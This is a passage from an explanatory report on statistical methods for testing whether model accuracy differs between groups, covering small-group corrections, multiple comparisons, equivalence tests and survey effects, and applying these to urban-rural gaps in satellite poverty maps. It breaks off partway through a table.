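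Suppose that ten groups of 25 have measured accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that the observed variance is 100. The average sampling variance is about 8² = 64. The corrected variance is 36, which means a true standard deviation of about 6 points. If the observed standard deviation were 7, the result would be 49 − 64 = −15, and the estimate would be zero. (That would show only that the variation is no larger than chance would produce, since ten small groups could still hide real differences.)

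Lum and colleagues used simulation to test six summary measures of how much accuracy differs between groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people equally among 5 to 150 groups with known accuracies and drew 1,000 samples for each set-up. All six measures overestimated the true differences, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, even if its true accuracy varied by the same amount in both cases.

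Bootstrap intervals make the problem worse because the original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds a second layer of about the same size. Subtracting the sampling variance once is therefore not enough, so Lum and colleagues subtract it almost twice from each bootstrap result. They tested this in simulations with 100 groups, whose accuracies were either all 80% or spread evenly between 10% and 90%. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in 95% of simulations.

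| Simulated groups | No correction | Subtracted once | Subtracted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, sizes from 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, sizes from 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured the variance in its recall across racial groups and across age groups. Without correction, the intervals for both variances excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities, but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, roughly 15 people, and only the high earners among them counted toward recall.

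### Small and intersecting groups

Splitting a test set by several attributes at once quickly produces tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these, 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the test set's 32 combinations of race, age and gender have fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so readers can't see how the model performs on each one.

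One alternative is to borrow information from other groups. A simple version moves each group's measured accuracy toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small:

estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured accuracy − average).

Here σ² is the group's sampling variance and τ² is the true variance between groups. The corrected variance above can serve as an estimate of τ². With τ² = 36 and σ² = 64, a group of 25 that scored 60% when the average was 80% gets an estimate of 80 − 0.36 × 20, or about 73%. A group of 2,500 with the same score would get an estimate close to 60%.

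Structured regression models a group's accuracy as a baseline plus adjustments for race, age and gender, plus an adjustment for the group's specific combination of the three. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The fitting procedure penalises large adjustments, so it keeps one only if the data support it, and it gives more weight to groups with precise measurements. With no penalty, the method returns the raw group figures, and with a very heavy penalty it gives every group the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty by testing how well different settings predict held-out data.

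Structured regression was tested on samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, with the values for all the admissions taken as the truth. Its estimates were much more accurate than the raw sample figures, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull estimates toward the average, including the formula above, were similarly accurate.

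But the regression can hide real failures in unusual groups. If a model fails six people with a particular combination of attributes but works well for everyone who shares only one of those attributes, the regression will make the model look more accurate for those six than it is. It therefore makes sense to publish the raw figure and the number of cases next to the adjusted estimate.

The usual interval formulas also fail for very small groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, measured accuracy is 100% and the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 2) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap has the same fault, because every resample contains only correct predictions.

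*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses a method according to group size. It divides people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether the model's prediction is yes or no. If every cell holds at least 30 people, it uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a flat prior that treats all possible proportions as equally likely and updates it with the observed counts. The method then draws many plausible sets of proportions and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. For a group of two with two correct predictions, the same Bayesian approach puts accuracy between 29% and 99%.

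They also used the census data, but compared the share of each group that the model classes as high earners with the share among everyone else. The table shows their 95% intervals for that difference, in percentage points.

| People in the group | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
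| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The first two methods give implausibly precise answers for a group of two people, but all three nearly agree for groups of 210 or more. The Bayesian interval for the smallest group is not fully reliable, because it depends heavily on the prior. Using the training data to set the prior moved the upper end of the interval from 48.8 points to between 0 and 4.

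Ferrara and colleagues tested differences in selection rates and recall, and their method extends to accuracy and other measures built from the same counts. They compared it with a common rule that flags any difference above 10 points. In the census data, this rule flagged a difference in a small group where the evidence was too weak, and missed a smaller but statistically clear difference in a large group.

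Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage, even if the model rejects every member. If a model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect one. In an aid programme that selects 10% of applicants, for example, a group of 20 would have nobody selected about 12% of the time by chance.

### Many comparisons

If researchers run m independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, on equally well-served groups, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 64% for 20 tests and 98% for 78, the number of subgroups in *KAISEN*.

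The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, m, so each of 15 comparisons must meet a threshold of 0.33%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5% even when groups overlap. The Holm version, which is slightly less strict, ranks the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) and compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both corrections reduce power, the chance of detecting a real gap. With 15 Bonferroni-corrected comparisons, telling 80% accuracy from 75% takes about 2,000 cases per group instead of 1,100.

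Running fewer tests therefore helps. Fifteen groups make 105 pairs, but comparing each group with people outside it takes only 15 tests. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) recommend a version of this, with the Holm correction, in *meval*, a software toolbox for medical imaging. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out younger men and older women, and a difference could come from gender, age or both.

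In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested their model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. A clustering algorithm sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups, and they compared the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy on all the other images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, and the difference was significant in 11 of them after a Bonferroni correction. The groups contained 223 to 4,354 images, which is enough to support such findings. The clustering algorithm had learned its groups on separate images, which matters because groups chosen for their bad results will look bad in the same data even if the cause was chance. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after inspecting the results, because correcting for the listed tests doesn't account for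 comparisons the researcher made by eye.

### Not significant, or small enough?

A non-significant result may mean that two groups have similar accuracy or that the test had too few cases. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of returning diabetes patients their model missed. The intervals were so wide that the researchers concluded the sample was too small, not that the model served the groups equally.

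In very large samples, even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 100,000 cases in each group, the difference between 80% and 79.5% accuracy is significant, though it may not matter to anyone.

Equivalence testing checks whether a gap is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. Ordinary tests assume that there is no gap until the data show one. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) instead uses tests that assume the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and a model passes only if the data show otherwise. In practice, researchers compare a confidence interval for the gap with the tolerance band.

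- If the whole interval is inside the band, any gap is small enough to accept.
- If the whole interval is outside, the gap is too large.
- If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the data do not settle the question.

With two groups of 25 at 80% accuracy, the confidence interval for the gap is about 44 points wide, so it cannot fit inside a tolerance of 5 points either way. If both groups have a true accuracy of 80%, the standard equivalence test at the 5% level needs about 1,100 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other.

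The US company Anterior applied a 5-point tolerance to its own software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) counted how often the software disagreed with nurses who reviewed the same cases. It disagreed in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's. The interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to +0.7 points, well within the 5-point tolerance.

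For race the difference was almost the same, 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but only 920 records stated race. The interval for the difference, −4.8 to +3.7 percentage points, fell just inside the band. Selvaraj and colleagues then ran three adjusted analyses, each accounting for differences in the insurers' guidelines and for one of sex, age or type of insurance. All three intervals extended beyond the band, and they called the result inconclusive. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.80, which less careful researchers could easily have reported as showing no racial disparity.

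The choice of tolerance deserves as much scrutiny as the statistics. When error rates are near 6%, a model could have an error rate almost twice as high for one group as for another and still fall within a 5-point tolerance.

How strict the test should be also depends on its purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main concern is to avoid false accusations, from screening for possible violations, where it is to avoid missing any. A ministry deciding where to collect more data could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a regulator imposing a fine.

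Verdicts close to the threshold are also sensitive to numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. When *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models with different settings, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the 5-point threshold changed, while none of the other 43 changed.

### Complications from household surveys

The formulas so far assume that test cases are independent and that each represents an equal share of the population. Household surveys violate both assumptions, and poverty maps add problems related to location. Some of these problems only make the comparison between groups less certain, while others can create or hide a gap.

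**Clustered sampling.** Households in one village tend to resemble each other, so a model that is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about its neighbours. If a survey has m households per cluster and the correlation between the errors of two households in a cluster is r, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Suppose a group has 500 households in 20 clusters of 25, and the correlation within clusters, r, is 0.1. The sample size is then divided by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the data are only as informative as 147 independent households. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for 500 independent households.

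Treating several recordings of the same speaker as independent can change a study's conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 speech recognition recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, the results suggested that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond their separate effects. The evidence for this extra effect disappeared when they first averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings, though the separate effects remained.

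Clustering by itself widens the interval around a gap but does not bias the gap itself. But it inflates summaries such as the largest gap or the variance between groups, because these grow with sampling noise. A correction that treats the 500 households as independent would subtract less than a third of the noise it should. Researchers can avoid this error by resampling whole clusters in the bootstrap.

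Clustering can also leak information if households from one village end up in both the training and the test data. The model may then rely on patterns specific to that village, which raises measured accuracy and can distort a comparison between groups if it happens more in one than in another. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review of methods for health surveys, describes the standard remedy of keeping each cluster entirely in either the training or the test data.

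Surveys also use stratification, which means sampling separately within regions or other categories so that each is represented. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) notes that clustering makes ordinary validation understate uncertainty while stratification makes it overstate it, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

**Survey weights.** Surveys often interview more people in small provinces than their population would justify, and supply weights to compensate. A group's accuracy in the population is then

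Σ W × c / Σ W,

where both sums run over the group's test cases, W is a case's survey weight, and c is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for each group and takes the difference between the highest and lowest results as its measure of disparity.

Ignoring the weights can distort the gap itself. Suppose half of 200 rural test households come from a remote province that contains only 10% of the rural population. The model is right for 60% of households there and 80% of the other rural households. Unweighted rural accuracy is 70%, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78%. If urban accuracy is 80%, the unweighted gap is 10 points and the true gap is 2. Weighting also widens the interval, because the results now depend mostly on half of the households and the effective sample falls from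 200 to about 122.

Weighting may make little difference in practice. One study in the review found that several types of model predicted individual outcomes in a US health survey about equally well with and without weights. But that study measured overall performance, and weights can matter more for a group whose members come from very different places.

Ignoring survey design can make intervals for prediction error very unreliable. *svylearn* (2026) cites earlier work by Adetunji and colleagues on predicting rare heart, kidney and metabolic conditions. With ordinary validation, their 95% intervals contained the true prediction error only 30.2% of the time. With a method that used weights, kept clusters together and recalibrated the predictions, the figure was 95.0%.

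**Displaced coordinates.** The Demographic and Health Surveys programme shifts the locations it publishes to protect respondents' privacy. According to *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025), it moves each urban cluster in a random direction by up to 2 km and each rural cluster by up to 5 km, except for 1% of rural clusters, which it moves by up to 10 km. The average shift is about 1 km in cities and 2.5 km in the countryside.

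This can distort an urban-rural comparison, since the two groups' locations contain different amounts of error. A satellite image 6.72 km wide, the size Pettersson and colleagues used, will always include an urban cluster if it is centred on the published location, but it will miss about a quarter of rural clusters. A model can then appear worse in the countryside partly because it was given images of the wrong place. The net effect is hard to predict, though, because wealth can change more over 1 km in a city than over several in farmland.

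**Random and spatially separated test sets.** *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) reports that random splits generally overestimate accuracy and that holding out whole areas can underestimate it, especially if the map only has to fill gaps between surveyed places. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) attributes this to distance: a test is realistic if its locations are about as far from the training data as the locations where people will use the map.

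How the data are split can distort comparisons between groups as well as overall accuracy. In a country where surveyed urban clusters are 2 km apart and rural ones 30 km apart, a random split gives nearly every urban test cluster a close neighbour in the training data. If the programme will operate in unsurveyed towns, the test exaggerates urban accuracy and therefore the urban-rural gap. Analysts should check the distances between test and training clusters separately for each group.

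Repeating the split many times does not solve this or measure sampling error. Algama and colleagues point out that variation across repeated splits shows only how sensitive the result is to how the data are divided. If a survey reached only 25 places in a group, 100 random splits will reuse the same 25 places.

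## How accurate are poverty maps within cities and within the countryside?

A cash programme that runs only in cities needs a map that separates poor neighbourhoods from richer ones, and a rural programme needs the same for villages. Poverty maps are usually less accurate at this than at ranking places across a whole country. Studies disagree about whether the maps are less accurate in cities or in the countryside, and some of the disagreement may come from the labels "urban" and "rural".

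### Urban and rural labels

Most studies take the urban or rural label from the survey, and each Demographic and Health Survey follows its own country's definition. In the ten-country study by Aiken and colleagues, the rural share of survey clusters ranged from 30% in Colombia to 64% in the Philippines. For Mexico, the study used the government's definition, under which a municipality is rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. The rule for the United States counts a sparsely populated area as rural if its largest town has fewer than 20,000 people. An area where most people live in one town of 10,000 could therefore be urban in Mexico and rural in the United States.

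Satellite-based classifications apply one rule everywhere but have their own weaknesses. *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa* (Kakooei, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. The European Commission's GHS-SMOD classifies squares 1 km wide by population density and the size of the surrounding settlement, and these squares are too coarse for many small African settlements. An older map, GRUMP, relies partly on night-time lights, so it overstates brightly lit rural areas and understates unlit or informal settlements.

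Kakooei and colleagues trained a neural network to classify Africa's land as urban, rural or unsettled in 10 m squares. Their map agreed with labels derived from household surveys 65% of the time, more often than GHS-SMOD did. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. Some of the mismatch may come from the surveys' displaced coordinates, which the researchers could correct only approximately. Even so, an analyst who swaps one set of labels for another may move many places between the groups.

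Moving places can create an accuracy gap without changing a single prediction. In the invented country used earlier to explain R², the variance of wealth is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.3 in both groups, so R² is 0.40 in each. Suppose a random tenth of the urban places get a rural label. The rural group now includes some much richer places, which raises its variance to 0.66. If its squared error stays at 0.3, its R² becomes 1 − 0.3/0.66, or about 0.55, while urban R² stays at 0.40. (Real borderline places tend to have middling wealth, so the effect would usually be smaller.)

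The label can also determine the model's inputs. In *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021) averaged their input data over a square 4.8 km wide around each urban cluster and 9.6 km wide around each rural one, because the surveys displace rural coordinates further. The rural averages therefore cover four times as much land. Aiken and colleagues also used larger areas for rural clusters, and they point out that this could raise or lower rural accuracy. Averaging makes villages look more alike, but it may also describe each one more precisely.

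### What the early maps showed

Researchers knew from the start that their models owed part of their accuracy to the contrast between city and countryside. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) mapped wealth for 19,669 clusters in 23 African countries. Their model explained about 70% of the variation in wealth in countries excluded from its training. It could still distinguish richer from poorer places when they tested it on urban and rural clusters separately. They also estimated that displaced coordinates lowered R² by about 0.07.

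Chi and colleagues also found that much of the accuracy of their map of all 135 low- and middle-income countries came from the difference between urban and rural areas, but that some remained within each group. In an unusually strict local test, they compared the map with a survey by the charity GiveDirectly of 5,703 households in three small areas of Kenya, which together covered 44 of the map's 2.4 km squares. The map explained 21% of the variation in poverty scores among those squares, compared with 76% for surveyed squares across Togo and 50% across Nigeria.

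This was a hard test, because wealth varied only about half as much among the 44 squares as across Kenya, and the charity's poverty score was not a pure wealth index. The correlation of 0.46 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.67 even if the squares are treated as independent.

### Ten countries compared

Aiken and colleagues measured the difference in 2023. They used Demographic and Health Surveys for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, and other large surveys or census data for India, Mexico and the United States. Their regions were survey clusters in the first seven countries and administrative or statistical areas in the other three.

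For the satellite data, they used a neural network with random weights that nobody had trained. It turns each 1 km image tile into 4,000 numbers, or features, that describe visual patterns. Aiken and colleagues averaged these over as many as 100 tiles per region. They then fitted a separate ridge regression for each country, which chooses the weights β that minimise

Σ (y − xβ)² + λ Σ β²,

where y is a region's wealth and x its list of features. The second term penalises large weights, which stops a model with thousands of features from fitting accidents in the training data. They set the strength of the penalty, λ, by testing different values within the training data. All their results are averages over 100 random splits.

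Across the ten countries, the rank correlation between predicted and true wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban regions, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural regions. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Some drop is to be expected, since wealth varies less within each group than across the country.

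| Country | Rural share of regions | Rank correlation, wealth model | Rank correlation, predicted urbanisation only | Group ranked more accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 30% | 0.83 | 0.70 | Urban |
| Peru | 39% | 0.83 | 0.74 | Urban |
| United States | 42% | 0.71 | 0.24 | Urban |
| Mexico | 56% | 0.83 | 0.57 | Rural |
| Honduras | 56% | 0.82 | 0.75 | Rural |
| Indonesia | 58% | 0.78 | 0.71 | Rural |
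| Nigeria | 59% | 0.83 | 0.72 | Rural |
| Kenya | 61% | 0.77 | 0.55 | Rural |
| Philippines | 64% | 0.72 | 0.63 | Rural |
| India | 94% | 0.74 | 0.26 | Rural |

In all ten countries, the model was more accurate for whichever group had more regions in the data. One possible reason is that minimising total squared error favours patterns that hold in the larger group. Another is that the larger group may contain more varied places, which are easier to rank. The study didn't test either explanation, and the pattern needs checking elsewhere because it was spotted after the fact in ten countries.

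### How much of the accuracy is urbanisation?

Aiken and colleagues suspected that their models were mostly detecting whether a place was urban. Cities are richer on average in all ten countries, and the images show a lot about urbanisation. Even before any training on wealth, the image features of two rural regions were much more alike than those of a rural and an urban region.

The most direct evidence comes from a second model, trained to predict whether a place is urban instead of how wealthy it is. Its output, a score between 0 and 1, was then used as a wealth estimate. In Honduras and Indonesia, this score ranked regions by wealth almost as well as the wealth model did, with a rank correlation only 0.07 lower. In Kenya and Mexico, the rank correlation was lower by 0.22 and 0.26, respectively.

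In India and the United States, however, the urbanisation score had a rank correlation with wealth of only about 0.25, compared with more than 0.7 for the wealth model. The wealth models there must have used something else in the images. The urbanisation score also carries more information than a yes-or-no label, because it can separate a big city from a small town. In Nigeria, its rank correlation with wealth was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the true label. The models may therefore have been measuring how built-up a place is, which is related to wealth within cities and within the countryside.

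In many cities, how built-up an area is doesn't reliably indicate how poor it is. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example from Phnom Penh in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*. The crowded district of Ou Ruessei Ti Bei has about the same poverty rate as the less dense Veal Sboy, while Kantaok is much poorer than Veal Sboy but about as urbanised. Unplanned settlements can be as dense as prosperous neighbourhoods, and industrial zones are bright at night although few people live there.

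Park and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to recognise how far a place is from services such as schools, hospitals and banks, how large its buildings are, and how bright it is at night. For brightness, they reduced the influence of lights from non-residential areas. The combined model predicted poverty better than existing methods in Phnom Penh, Dhaka and Cape Town, so satellite images evidently contain information about urban poverty that the earlier methods did not capture.

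### Simulated aid programmes

Aiken and colleagues next simulated programmes that use the satellite map to target the poorest fifth of regions. A national programme would have found 54% to 71% of these regions, depending on the country. A programme confined to cities would have found 46% to 65% of the poorest fifth of urban regions, and one confined to the countryside would have found 38% to 73% of the poorest fifth of rural regions. Random selection would find 20% in each case.

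They also checked how the national programme would divide its places between city and countryside. The table orders the countries by the rank correlation between wealth and the urban label.

| Country | Correlation of wealth with urban label | Rural share of selected regions, using surveys | Rural share of selected regions, using the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.77 | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Honduras | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
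| Colombia | 0.72 | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Indonesia | 0.72 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 0.60 | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Philippines | 0.53 | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Mexico | 0.51 | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| India | 0.30 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| United States | 0.28 | 50.0% | 52.1% |

The map gave rural areas too small a share of the selected regions in eight countries, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, and too large a share in the Philippines and the United States, by 3.3 and 2.1 points. A difference of a few points can matter a lot to the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share falls from 9.7% to 6.4%, so cities lose a third of their places. The totals also don't show errors within each group. Outside the United States, most selected regions are rural, so most of the errors there must involve one rural region taking the place of another.

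### Why aid goes to the wrong areas

Two mechanisms could produce these results, and they work in opposite directions. Shrinkage toward the mean makes rural areas look richer than they are and pushes some of them out of the poorest fifth. If a model relies on signs of urbanisation, such as buildings and roads, to predict wealth, it will rate slums too highly, and rural regions will take their place in the poorest fifth.

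The baseline adds random noise to true wealth to show the effect of random error alone, which should rank rural areas too high. In most countries the satellite predictions also ranked rural areas too high, but usually by less than the baseline did. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the predictions' reliance on urbanisation partly offsets the effect of random error. In the Philippines and the United States, the satellite predictions ranked rural areas too low while the baseline ranked them too high, so ordinary random error can't explain the result there.

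Average rank error doesn't always predict who gets aid, because only errors that move a region across the cut-off change the selection. In Nigeria, the map ranked rural areas slightly too poor on average, but they still got too few places in the programme.

The reason for the differences between countries is less certain. Aiken and colleagues argue that models miss the urban poor where wealth and urbanisation are weakly related. That fits the United States, but the correlation is nearly as low in India as in the United States, and slightly lower in Mexico than in the Philippines. In both India and Mexico, the map gave rural areas too little.

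They also looked for each mechanism in the 100 random splits for each country. Splits with more shrinkage tended to give less aid to rural areas in all ten countries, but the correlation was weak everywhere except Kenya, where it was −0.31. Splits in which the wealth predictions followed urbanisation more closely tended to give more aid to rural areas in the United States, with a correlation of 0.47. Elsewhere this correlation was below 0.2, and in three countries it had the wrong sign. With 100 splits, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.2.

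### Recalibration

Aiken and colleagues tried two simple corrections. Mean recalibration adds a constant to every prediction in a group:

corrected prediction = ŷ + (average of y in the group − average of ŷ in the group),

with both averages taken from the training data. If rural regions average −0.7 in the survey and −0.5 on the map, for instance, the method subtracts 0.2 from every rural prediction. Threshold recalibration leaves the predictions alone and gives each group a fixed share of the programme's places, equal to its share of the poorest fifth in the training data.

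Mean recalibration raised the rural share of aid in every country. This often brought the allocation closer to the correct one, and R² rose by up to 0.02. But rural areas in the Philippines and the United States already received too much, so the correction could make the allocation worse. In Mexico it turned a rural shortfall into a surplus. Threshold recalibration worked better, bringing the rural share close to the correct one in all ten countries. The random splits partly explain this result, because they give the training and test regions nearly the same mix of rich and poor places.

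Adding the same number to every urban prediction or setting a separate urban quota changes the balance between urban and rural regions, but not the order of the urban regions. A programme confined to cities would therefore select the same regions as before.

The corrections also require a true urban or rural label for every place on the map, including places that no survey has covered. When Aiken and colleagues instead used labels predicted from the satellite images, threshold recalibration brought no improvement, and mean recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries. They suggest that these labels add little because they come from the same images, and largely the same patterns, as the wealth predictions.

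A better settlement map could help, and Kakooei and colleagues propose using theirs as an input to wealth models. But they built it from daytime images and night-time lights, which many poverty maps already use, so it might have the same problem. Official boundaries or a recent census would provide more independent labels.

Another approach is to keep the estimates unchanged and make their margins of error reliable in both settings. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this for 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural places from the data of Yeh and colleagues, in which the urban and rural wealth distributions differ strongly. Simply combining the ranges from an urban model and a rural model produced ranges wider than necessary.

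### Is the city or the countryside harder to map?

Several later studies found higher accuracy within the countryside than within cities. The Sri Lankan study by Algama and colleagues is the clearest case. In 200 tests on held-out blocks of neighbouring divisions, the rank correlation averaged 0.756 among rural divisions and 0.516 among urban ones.

The model's training may explain part of this gap. Every division below the asset-index cut-off was rural, so the training data contained no poor urban divisions and gave the model little basis for learning what separates poorer towns from richer ones. The asset index is also an imperfect reference measure, since it missed eight of the 25 areas that were poorest by consumption.

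Algama and colleagues also found larger errors in places unlike their surroundings, such as a poor division among richer ones. They measured this contrast as the difference between a division's asset score and the average score of its eight nearest neighbours. The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions with the greatest contrast than in the third with the least.

The relationship between contrast and error is weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.079. It covers rich enclaves as well as poor ones, and mistakes in the census index could inflate both contrast and error. Adding features that compared each division's satellite data with its neighbours' made almost no difference. The finding is compatible with models overlooking small pockets of poverty, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

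Other evidence also suggests that poverty maps are more accurate in the countryside. Kakooei and colleagues report that an earlier African wealth map by Pettersson and co-workers was more accurate in rural areas. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* (2024) found slightly smaller errors in rural places. However, smaller errors don't necessarily mean that a map ranks places by wealth more accurately, because errors tend to be smaller wherever wealth varies less.

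*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) used phone data to predict the asset wealth of individual users. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, where the samples were nationally representative, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally, 0.33 to 0.51 among urban people and 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. The Ivorian sample had only 773 people in total, so small differences there mean little.

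Accuracy fell within cities and within the countryside even with phone records, which the 2023 study had suggested might help to distinguish wealth levels there. Phone records contain no pictures of buildings or roads, so the narrower range of wealth within each group probably explains much of the drop whatever the data source, and better images alone may not remove it.

### New places and land-cover maps

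Which group fares better can also depend on whether the model has training data from the same area. The evidence comes from land-cover mapping, in which a model labels every pixel of a satellite image as, for example, road, forest or farmland. *Segmenting across places* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses images from urban and rural districts of three Chinese cities. It measures accuracy by intersection over union, averaged over seven types of land: for each type, the number of pixels the model labels correctly divided by the number that either the model or the reference assigns to that type.

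When the training and test images came from the same districts, accuracy was slightly higher in rural areas. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model in eight districts and tested it in four others. They also tried two adaptation methods, which use the model's more confident predictions for the new districts as extra training labels.

| Test | Rural accuracy | Urban accuracy | Rural minus urban |
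|---|---|---|---|
| Same districts as in training | 0.632 | 0.597 | +0.035 |
| New districts, no adaptation | 0.364 | 0.486 | −0.122 |
| New districts, class-balanced self-training | 0.374 | 0.523 | −0.149 |
| New districts, instance adaptive self-training | 0.376 | 0.493 | −0.117 |

Accuracy fell in both cities and the countryside when the model was applied to new districts. It fell much further in the countryside, which went from being mapped more accurately than cities to less accurately. This was probably partly because rural images differed more between the training districts and the new ones than urban images did. Buildings had similar shapes and layouts in every city but varied across rural areas.

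Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation raises overall accuracy but widens the urban-rural gap. Measured by average accuracy, only class-balanced self-training widened the gap, while the other method narrowed it slightly. But both methods made the model worse at the type of rural land it already mapped least well, where accuracy fell from 0.061 to 0.017 with one method and 0.030 with the other. Only four districts were new, two urban and two rural, so the size of the gap may depend heavily on which districts they were.

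Poverty maps could show the same reversal. The ten-country study split regions at random, so most test regions probably had training regions nearby. It found that rural areas were easier to rank in seven countries, but this may not be true in a province that no survey has reached. The rural advantage in Sri Lanka remained in a test on held-out blocks, although those blocks were small and had training data close by.

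*Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2022) introduces FairDCL, a three-part method for narrowing the urban-rural gap in land-cover mapping. It addresses the common problem that a model may learn to recognise roads by features such as grey paving and lane markings, and then miss winding or sandy ones.

1. A network first learns from images without land-cover labels. It learns to give similar numerical descriptions to altered versions of the same image and different descriptions to different images.
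2. During this stage, a penalty discourages descriptions that reveal whether an image is urban or rural. It applies to small patches of the image as well as to the whole.
3. A small additional network then learns to label land cover from these descriptions, using a limited number of labelled images.

On images from China and Slovenia, FairDCL produced smaller urban-rural gaps in accuracy than competing methods and higher accuracy for the worse-served group, without lowering overall accuracy. It requires urban and rural labels for the images in the first stage, whereas recalibration requires them for every place on the final map.

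Making a model ignore whether an image is urban or rural would be harder for poverty than for land cover. A land-cover model loses little by ignoring the difference, because a road counts as a road in both settings. But the difference is one of the strongest predictors of wealth, so a poverty model that ignored it would probably rank places less accurately across the country as a whole.

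## Are predictions less accurate for the poorest?

Predictions shrink toward the mean, so even the best possible poverty map makes poor places look richer than they are. To show that a model serves the poor badly, an analyst has to find error beyond this unavoidable amount.

### Grouping places by wealth

Grouping places by wealth is awkward because wealth is also what the map predicts. A place falls into the poorest fifth of a survey partly because of factors that a model cannot predict. Some don't show in satellite images, such as the closure of a factory that still stands. Others are due to chance, because interviewers visit only some of the households.

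The apparent size of the error therefore depends on how analysts form the groups. They can group places by the reference survey, by predicted wealth, or by a second measurement, such as a separate survey of the same places. The table compares these options for one invented model. Wealth follows a bell curve, the survey values have a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts as well as its images allow, with an R² of 0.6. Sampling noise makes up a tenth of the variance of the survey values. The second survey is equally noisy, but its errors are independent of the first one's.

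| Basis for the groups | Signed error, poorest fifth | Signed error, richest fifth | Mean squared error, poorest fifth | Mean squared error, middle fifth |
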